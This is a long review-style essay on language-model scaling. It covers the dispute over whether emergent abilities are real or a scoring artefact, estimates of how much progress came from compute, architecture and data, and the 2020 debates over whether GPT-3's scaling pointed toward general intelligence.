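Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on a task that needs the ability stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. They collected dozens of examples from several families of models. They reported that three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and four- to five-digit addition at 175 billion. In Google's LaMDA, asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step began to help with mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters.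 Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They added that better training data might lower the scale at which an ability appears.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score answers. If a model's loss on each token of an answer is ℓ, it gets each token right with probability e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of the answer right with probability e^(−Lℓ). The loss can therefore fall smoothly while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

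Suppose that six models of increasing size each give five-digit answers, one token per digit:

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | All five digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.0 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Accuracy per digit rises by 10 points at each step, while the share of fully correct answers rises by 2 points at the first step and 26 at the last. A small test exaggerates the jump, because on 50 questions the weakest model has about a 60% chance of getting none right and seeming to lack the ability entirely.

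Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped sharply with model size when they required exact answers, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

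"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published claims of emergence, the sudden appearance of abilities in larger models, on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two measures, whether the model's output matched the answer exactly or whether its top choice was the right option. Neither gives partial credit. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

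Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling as models grew, even while the models' scores were still close to chance. But they pointed out that this neither explains the later jump in scores nor predicts the scale at which it will occur.

Real errors are not independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula alone cannot convert accuracy per token into a forecast. In practice people often need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong line may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many of the reported jumps did not require a sudden change inside the model, but not that someone in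 2020 could have predicted them.

### What later experiments found

Some jumps in ability remain when researchers change the scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in their training on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose sharply only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The probability of the correct choice and the Brier score also improved only below that level, although both give partial credit.

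Chance may account for part of the sudden jumps in ability. Scaling studies usually train one model of each size, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models able to do the longer sums and others mostly unable to. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when a model happened to land in the successful cluster.

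The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of exact answers, so the scoring method had not created them. The team found the same split on MMLU after resetting the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model and retraining it 80 times. All the runs of a model three times larger scored around chance or above. Nobody can afford to train GPT-3 hundreds of times, so it is unknown whether its jump in arithmetic was partly luck.

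Researchers still disagree about how many abilities they can forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Results also depended on the set-up. For example, one test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another.

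Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple got better results by predicting accuracy directly from training compute. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. After a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of compute. If multiplying compute by some factor halves this logarithm, repeating that multiplication raises accuracy from 10% to 32%, then to 56%, 75% and 87%. Accuracy rises fast in the middle of the curve, but researchers can predict this rise from the early part.

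Krajewski and colleagues forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any they had used to fit their formula, and were off by about 2 percentage points on average. However, they fitted the formula only to runs that already scored at least 5 points above chance, so the result is of little help in predicting when a model will begin to succeed at a task on which all smaller models fail. The forecasts also covered a smaller increase in compute than the one between GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version and the full model, which took more than 13 times as much.

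How well loss predicts ability also depends on which models one compares. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. But researchers cannot use this relationship to predict what those abilities will be before someone has trained a model to that loss.

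The relation between prediction error and ability is much weaker when models differ in their data and later training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking the models by loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by test scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.81 when the researchers instead measured how well each model predicted the steps of worked solutions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right next step, so this method can detect progress that a pass-or-fail score misses.

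The order in which abilities appear is more regular than their exact timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when different models reached fixed levels of accuracy during pretraining. The order was similar across models, with a correlation of 0.81, and tasks that combine several skills usually came after the skills they combine. The researchers could also use the models' internal representations to predict much of the course of learning on simple combined tasks that they had held out.

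By late 2026, neither side's original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. According to the review, researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Forecasts made in 2020

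*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 forum post, forecast the abilities of larger models by extending, mostly by eye, the trends in the eight GPT-3 models' published scores on 63 tests. About half the skills seemed unlikely to improve much with size, including WiC, on which PaLM later scored above chance. The post predicted that the rest, including TriviaQA and arithmetic, would keep improving, but warned that eight models were few to extrapolate from.

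An early version of the later dispute about emergence appeared in the comments. One reader suggested that performance on tasks where it seemed to be levelling off might suddenly improve with a larger model, as it had on arithmetic. The writer replied that the improvement in arithmetic only looked sudden because of how OpenAI had drawn the graph.

In 2020, people could extend the loss curve with some confidence, but they couldn't predict as reliably what a model at a given loss would be able to do. This weakened both predictions of AGI based on the curve and predictions of failure, since the next model might be able to do a task on which every existing model scored at chance.

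## How much of the progress came from size, architecture and data

Between 2012 and 2025, language models grew by many orders of magnitude, and researchers changed how the models worked and what text they learned from. To compare these changes, researchers measure each one by the training compute it saves.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and the new one takes 10¹⁹, the gain is 10. Gains multiply when improvements do not interfere with each other, so two improvements that each halve the compute give a fourfold gain together.

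A method's gain at one scale may not hold at another. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls a method scale-independent if its gain is the same at every level of training compute, and scale-dependent if the gain changes. In these invented figures, method A is scale-independent and method B is scale-dependent.

| Loss to reach | Old method (FLOP) | Method A (FLOP) | Gain of A | Method B (FLOP) | Gain of B |
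|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| 3.0 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 2.5 | 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50 |

A researcher who compared the two methods only at the smallest scale would rate them equal. If the field adopted method B once and then raised its budgets every year, B's advantage over the old method would keep growing, and it would look as though researchers kept inventing better methods.

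### An estimate from published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 models published by other researchers between 2012 and 2023 to estimate the total gain from better methods. They compared the models' losses on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank. They modified the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each training token became more effective by a constant percentage every year. If a later model does better than its size and training text would predict, the difference counts as an effect of better methods.

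"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for somewhat under two thirds of the progress and better methods for the rest.

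Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each change contributed to the improvement from one model to another, for particular pairs of models. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages what each change adds over every possible order of introducing the changes.

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
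| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

Scale accounts for more than 90% of the improvement from an early transformer to GPT-3, as expected, since the design hardly changed. "Better methods" includes better training text, because the analysis cannot separate the effects of cleaner data from those of using the same data better.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the dataset shows even half that gain. Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations may help only above or below a certain scale, an effect they left out of their formula. For the transformer alone, they estimated a gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. But they assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated gain barely depended on compute, at 6.6 for 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for 10²⁵.

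The yearly rate may also be biased, according to *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025). The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. If laboratories with better methods feel less need for large datasets, their models do well on little text, so the analysis underestimates how much extra text helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time. Controlled experiments put the data exponent at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. The yearly rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so a first correction would make the estimated progress in using data about nine times slower.

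If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. That is probably too low, since the experiments described below found a larger gain even in tiny models. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and that the bias would be reversed if the laboratories with the best methods also had the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated at 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of that correlation.

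In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thought that efficiency was improving several-fold each year, because different methods of estimating it roughly agree. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on the MMLU exam questions, which implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Such comparisons may overstate the gain, because if a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger one.

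### Testing the changes directly

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained their own models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead of relying on published ones. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older version | Gain |
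|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before attention | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains were even smaller in combination. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made since 2017 together, the individual results predicted that efficiency would fall by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Replacing one part creates a mismatch with the others, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

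The whole change from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9 at this loss. Including published estimates for three innovations that the team did not test, such as better datasets, raises the total only to about 76, far short of 22,000.

Much of the gap may come from scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Cutting that part of the loss by a tenth therefore takes about 3.1 times as much compute for a transformer and 4.8 times as much for an LSTM, so each such cut increases the transformer's compute advantage by about half. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fitted curves beyond the experiments, to training budgets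 typical of 2017, gives a ratio of about 77.

The refinements made to the transformer after 2017 barely changed the scaling exponent, which was −0.089 without them. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used in a typical large training run in 2023. Because gains multiply, they calculated each change's share of the total from the logarithms of the gains.

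| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain, and both save more compute as budgets grow. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times as large as that total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference.

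Nearly all of the large numbers depend on extrapolation. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, and the biggest LSTM had 20.5 million. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain for 2023 could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains fall within the range of the experiments, so they deserve much more confidence.

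The comparison may have been unfair to either design. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found LSTMs weakest far into a passage, so longer passages would probably have favoured the transformer.

The Chinchilla gain is calculated from the constants printed in DeepMind's paper, not measured in an experiment. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected those constants. Using the corrected values lowers the gain from 3.7 to about 2.3 but barely changes the share of progress due to the two scale-dependent changes.

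That share may be too low. The largest of the "other changes" is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the many small networks in a layer, so a model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design gives a constant twofold gain, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the gain grows with compute and is more than sevenfold for a model with 17.5 billion parameters.

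When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year. The same models show no growth compared with ordinary transformers, because their gain over those is assumed to be a constant factor of two.

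### Better data and better designs

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web dataset, so their experiments could not show the effect of better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that this effect is large, though the essay acknowledges that it offers little detailed evidence. It notes that Qwen3 performs far better than the earlier Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture, and credits Qwen3's larger and more relevant training data. The essay proposes training old and new designs on both old and new datasets to see where the gains come from.

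An experiment published in September 2026 did this for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year, the researchers chose one published training recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens and was built to imitate GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a classifier selected for its expected effect on model performance.

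The researchers trained all 49 combinations at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and some at budgets of up to 10¹⁹, using the same tokenizer and context length throughout. They chose the best model size for each budget. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, and switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes gave 3.7. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so neither kind of improvement seemed to depend much on the other. But in terms of compute saved, the improvements seem to overlap, as the individual components did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. Both together gave a gain of about 15, while multiplying the two separate gains would give 44.

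The result for data depends on what the tests measure. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with easy questions in ordinary English. Some of the gain may also come from choosing text that resembles the tests. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compares newer models to a child whose parents have drilled them for a particular exam.

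Selecting better text may also matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text harms it more. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on about 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text with training on five filtered versions of the same text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text, however long it trained. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best with the unfiltered text. They even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together.

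The models in that study had to reread a small collection many times, which favours keeping more of it. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models read each document only once. Keeping the best 3% of the text worked best at small compute budgets, and looser filters worked better as compute increased. Filtering is still useful, since Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered web would beat one standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about three million times GPT-3's training compute.

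The September 2026 experiment was also small, using at most a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Its researchers warn that the gain of 3.7 probably understates the value of model research, which contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible. A change that keeps a large run stable or within memory may save no compute in a small model that would have trained anyway. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) likewise denies that architecture research is mostly a search for small reductions in loss.

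### Why size and architecture cannot be separated

If a design's value depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, which is not meant as a realistic model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose that algorithm quality and training compute both start at 1. Raising only algorithm quality to 10 leaves capability unchanged, while raising only compute to 10 increases capability tenfold. Raising both increases it a hundredfold. Better algorithms therefore appear to add nothing if they come before the extra compute, but a further tenfold gain if they come after it.

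The experiments with LSTMs suggest a milder version of the same relationship. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' curves to GPT-3's training compute implies that an LSTM trained with that much compute would do only about as well as an early transformer trained with a five-hundredth of it, roughly what OpenAI used for the 350-million-parameter model in the GPT-3 series. The exact ratio is unreliable because the calculation extends the LSTM curve more than a millionfold. But if the LSTM curve is flatter, using GPT-3's compute before the transformer existed would have brought much less improvement.

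Over the decade as a whole, progress therefore came from both size and architecture, because a change of architecture made additional size much more useful. The redesigned LSTM tested by Beck and colleagues suggests that the transformer may not have been the only design that could do this.

OpenAI hardly changed the design between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it could take advantage of the transformer's steeper scaling curve without inventing anything comparable to the transformer. GPT-3 shows how far an existing design could go with more resources, but not that the field could have reached the same point by enlarging the designs of 2012.

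Scale can also help researchers recognise a good design. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and test. An improvement that helps mainly in large models can look minor in a small experiment. Forethought points out that at 2026 budgets, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly overlook the difference.

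## The argument that scaling brought general intelligence closer

In 2020, anyone who took GPT-3 as evidence about AGI was making a claim about models nobody had trained yet. They needed reasons to think that better text prediction would eventually amount to general intelligence, and that this would happen at a model size someone could afford to train. Gwern's essay argued for both points in more detail than anyone else's.

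### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the scaling hypothesis. On the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales well, such as attention, they only need to train ever larger networks on enough varied data. Sophisticated behaviour then appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. On the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain before scaling it up. Both versions require a lot of computing power, but researchers have much less left to invent if the strong version is correct.

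Gwern's argument starts from the training loss, which was still falling along the same trend at 175 billion parameters. It also relies on in-context learning, which nobody had designed into the model. Gwern's explanation is that a large network can represent many possible solutions to its training task, and training finds the superficial ones first. Memorising a few sums takes less capacity than learning a procedure for addition. But the internet contains too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and training the procedure becomes the more compact solution. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of slightly different tasks may do best by developing a general way to learn tasks.

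Gwern calls this pattern the "blessings of scale" and gives examples from outside language. Programs trained on a few hundred levels of CoinRun, a simple video game, learned those levels and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. These examples, like Sutton's, are mostly successes, so they show that the pattern is common but not how often it fails.

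GPT-3 was also crude. It read only text, in one direction, using a design from 2018, and Gwern thought engineers already knew several ways to improve it. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022) develops this argument. A transformer has to store all its knowledge in fixed parameters and do a fixed amount of computation per token, yet it performs well, and DeepMind's Gato used a single transformer for 604 different tasks. If such a restricted design can do this much, a less restricted one should do more. The essay's median date for AGI was around 2030.

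GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies. Gwern put its training cost at about $5 million, roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project, and estimated that a model 100 times larger would cost at most a hundredth as much as the project. GPT-3's training compute was only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters could be built for $10 million to $100 million.

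### Why better prediction might require understanding

Gwern calls the link between prediction and intelligence the pretraining thesis. Gwern describes a model's progress in bits per character, a form of loss that uses base-2 logarithms and averages over characters instead of tokens.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned, on Gwern's account |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
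| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person |

A language model improves quickly early in training because every character it reads gives information about letter frequencies. Later errors are rarer and harder to correct. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering whether someone in a story is dead lowers it by far less. Gwern infers that removing the last small part of the loss requires most of what people call intelligence, because a model can do so only by getting causes, motives and arguments right.

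Gwern had long found this thesis logically sound but unconvincing, "too much like a magic trick". Computer scientists know of algorithms that would solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might likewise take more text than exists, or a model might use all its capacity to learn facts and style. Gwern thought GPT-3 resolved this doubt by showing that the method worked at a price a company had already paid.

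Human performance at predicting text turned out to be a poor target. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. The figure of 0.7 bits comes from older experiments with a different method, so the results are not directly comparable. But small models were far from matching people at reasoning, so a model can predict text better than a person without a person's understanding. This finding does not refute Gwern's argument about perfect prediction, but nobody knows how close to perfect a model's predictions would have to be.

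### An error in the size of the gain

Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further 30% would bring. But the two numbers are in different units. The 3.3 is in bits (the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10), while the 1.73 comes from an OpenAI formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25%.

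The correction makes further scaling look more promising. Gwern's formula predicts that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of 1.24, 28% lower than GPT-3's. The improvement would therefore be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, rather than much smaller.

However, Gwern's formula has no floor, a level below which the loss cannot fall. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, which has one, a thousandfold increase in compute, divided well between parameters and training text, removes about 70% of the loss above the floor but only a small percentage of the total loss. Neither percentage measures how much more intelligent the model would be.

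### An update between two hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much GPT-3 should have changed someone's mind. Suppose a reader in early 2020 considers two hypotheses. The compute hypothesis is that AGI mainly requires more computing power, and that existing kinds of network would reach it at sufficient scale. The ideas hypothesis is that AGI mainly requires methods that nobody has invented. The reader gives the compute hypothesis a probability of 20%.

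OpenAI then reports that a model over 100 times larger has stayed on the trend and can learn tasks from its prompt. Suppose this result had an 80% chance under the compute hypothesis and a 30% chance under the ideas hypothesis. The prior odds for the compute hypothesis are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 80/30 gives odds of 0.67, so the probability that the compute hypothesis is true rises from 20% to 40%.

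Estimating a date from this requires a further assumption. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 under the compute hypothesis and 15% under the ideas hypothesis. Before GPT-3, the overall chance was 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15%, or 22%. The table varies only the chance of the result under the ideas hypothesis. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of GPT-3's results if AGI mainly lacks ideas | Probability of the compute hypothesis afterwards | Chance of AGI by 2040 afterwards |
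|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 38% |
| 30% | 40% | 29% |
| 70% | 22% | 23% |
| 80% | 20% | 22% |

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much GPT-3 should have surprised someone who thought AGI needed new ideas. If that person would have expected the same result, then the result, however impressive, is not evidence for or against that view.

The smooth loss curve is weak evidence that scaling brought general intelligence closer. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted it, and someone can expect text prediction to keep improving without expecting it to lead to AGI. In-context learning is stronger evidence, because many researchers had expected that learning from a few examples would need specially designed methods.

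Estimates of when AGI will arrive change less than the probability of the compute hypothesis, because the hypothesis can be true without AGI arriving soon. The LessWrong commenter whose confidence in scaling rose from 60% to 90%, a sixfold increase in the odds, made a similar distinction. Their odds of being within five years of transformative AI rose by a factor of only 1.7.

Dividing the possibilities into two is also a simplification. The main obstacle to AGI could be a lack of the right training data, or of a better training task than predicting text, and it is unclear whether either counts as a missing idea. Several objections to the argument concern such cases.

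### Whether GPT-3 was more intelligent than GPT-2

nostalgebraist, the blogger who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, made a more careful case in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft signed nost (2021). The draft accepts much of the enthusiasts' argument. Loss will keep falling as people add compute and data, it may fall all the way to the floor, and a model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict every text perfectly, it would have to be able to write an advanced mathematics textbook or play every part in a debate among leading economists.

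nost's disagreement is about speed. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more compute, the trend matters soon. If it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times more, the trend is irrelevant even though everything else in the argument is true. According to nost, the enthusiasts' usual evidence for the faster rate was a single comparison, in which GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2.

That understates the evidence somewhat, since OpenAI had tested eight models trained the same way. But OpenAI tested all eight through prompts, and nost thought prompts were a bad way to measure ability. A model is trained only to continue text plausibly, which can mean imitating a writer who gets things wrong, so it may score low on a task it can do. A larger model that scores higher may be better at the task, or only better at guessing which task the prompt writer meant.

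After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tests they shared, though it was about 500 times smaller. nost saw two possible explanations. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or the extra parameters had added very little intelligence. The published results were not enough to determine which was right.

Experiments by janus, another pseudonymous writer, supported the criticism of prompts. When GPT-3 did badly at translating French without examples, it had often produced a blank line or repeated the French. Examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear. In another test, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time from a plain description, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with a prompt that had no examples but looked like documentation for the programming language Python.

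nost also doubted that larger models had gained new kinds of ability. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters named George Washington whichever president a question asked for, and that only models with about 3 billion understood the order of presidents. nost gave GPT-2 models a plain list of presidents instead and looked at their ten most likely next names. Even small models often had the right one among them. On this view, a small model already has a weak form of most abilities, and a larger one goes longer between failures but fails just as badly when it does.

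In reply, janus argued that longer intervals between failures can amount to a new ability in practice. If a task takes 100 tokens and a single bad token ruins it, raising the accuracy of each token from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from almost nothing to 37%. nost agreed that this could happen but pointed out that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, and prose had improved smoothly. A slightly odd word rarely ruins a story, so janus's argument applies best to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a single error can ruin the result.

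By the time nost published the draft in November 2021, two of its claims needed correction. P-tuning, which trains the prompt instead of the model, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so researchers could measure hidden abilities after all. And early results from the BIG-bench collection showed performance on some tasks rising suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

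nost had also predicted that future language models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That forecast has failed, since later models have proved open mathematical conjectures. But developers gave those models extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning, so their success does not show that more pretraining alone would have been enough.

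### Whether predicting text leads to reasoning

Some critics accepted that GPT-3 was a large improvement but denied that it was progress towards AGI. In a 2020 online debate, one of them compared it to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, and to the Go program AlphaGo. Deep Blue had shown that a machine could play chess at the highest level without something like general intelligence, which people had once thought it would need. If GPT-3 could write fluently without being able to reason, fluent writing might be another task that doesn't require general intelligence.

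This objection makes GPT-3's results more probable under the ideas hypothesis. The critic called GPT-3 "significantly weaker" evidence of this kind than the game programs, and there are good reasons for the qualification. Deep Blue could not play draughts or translate text, while GPT-3 attempted dozens of tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. Text also records the results of almost every kind of intellectual work, whereas chess positions contain no information about medicine or law. People disagreed about whether GPT-3 could reason, and another participant was unwilling to rule out that a larger version would.

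The participants who doubted that GPT-3 could reason disagreed about what was missing. One blamed the transformer and expected a better architecture to reach AGI by training on the same text. The critic who had mentioned Deep Blue thought the problem was the training task, so a better architecture might fail too. Text prediction is a route to AGI only on the first view, and researchers would still have to invent the architecture.

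*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, an essay from early 2022, gives more specific reasons for doubt. It argues that neural networks mostly interpolate, meaning that they fill the gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on points from part of the curve y = x² can fit that part closely and still go wrong outside it, because it has not learned the rule. Science depends on finding rules, such as Galileo's observation that a pendulum's period depends on its length and not on its weight. The author doubted that a larger GPT could work out such a principle from descriptions of pendulums and apply it consistently. GPT-3 scored only 35% on conceptual physics questions at about high-school level, where guessing gives 25%.

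One commenter replied that a network sees far too few examples to fill in the space of possible texts by simple interpolation. If it instead interpolates in an internal space it has learned, the term "interpolation" no longer implies much of a limit, because distant texts may be close together in that space. The reply shows that calling networks interpolators does not settle what they can do, though it does not prove that they find rules.

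The essay's second argument is that many functions fit the same data, so training is unlikely to find the true one. Commenters answered that, by the same reasoning, trained networks should fail on all new data. Infinitely many functions fit the training examples and do badly on everything else, yet trained networks usually do well on new data, so something in the training process must favour simpler functions. The author agreed that this part of the essay was sloppy.

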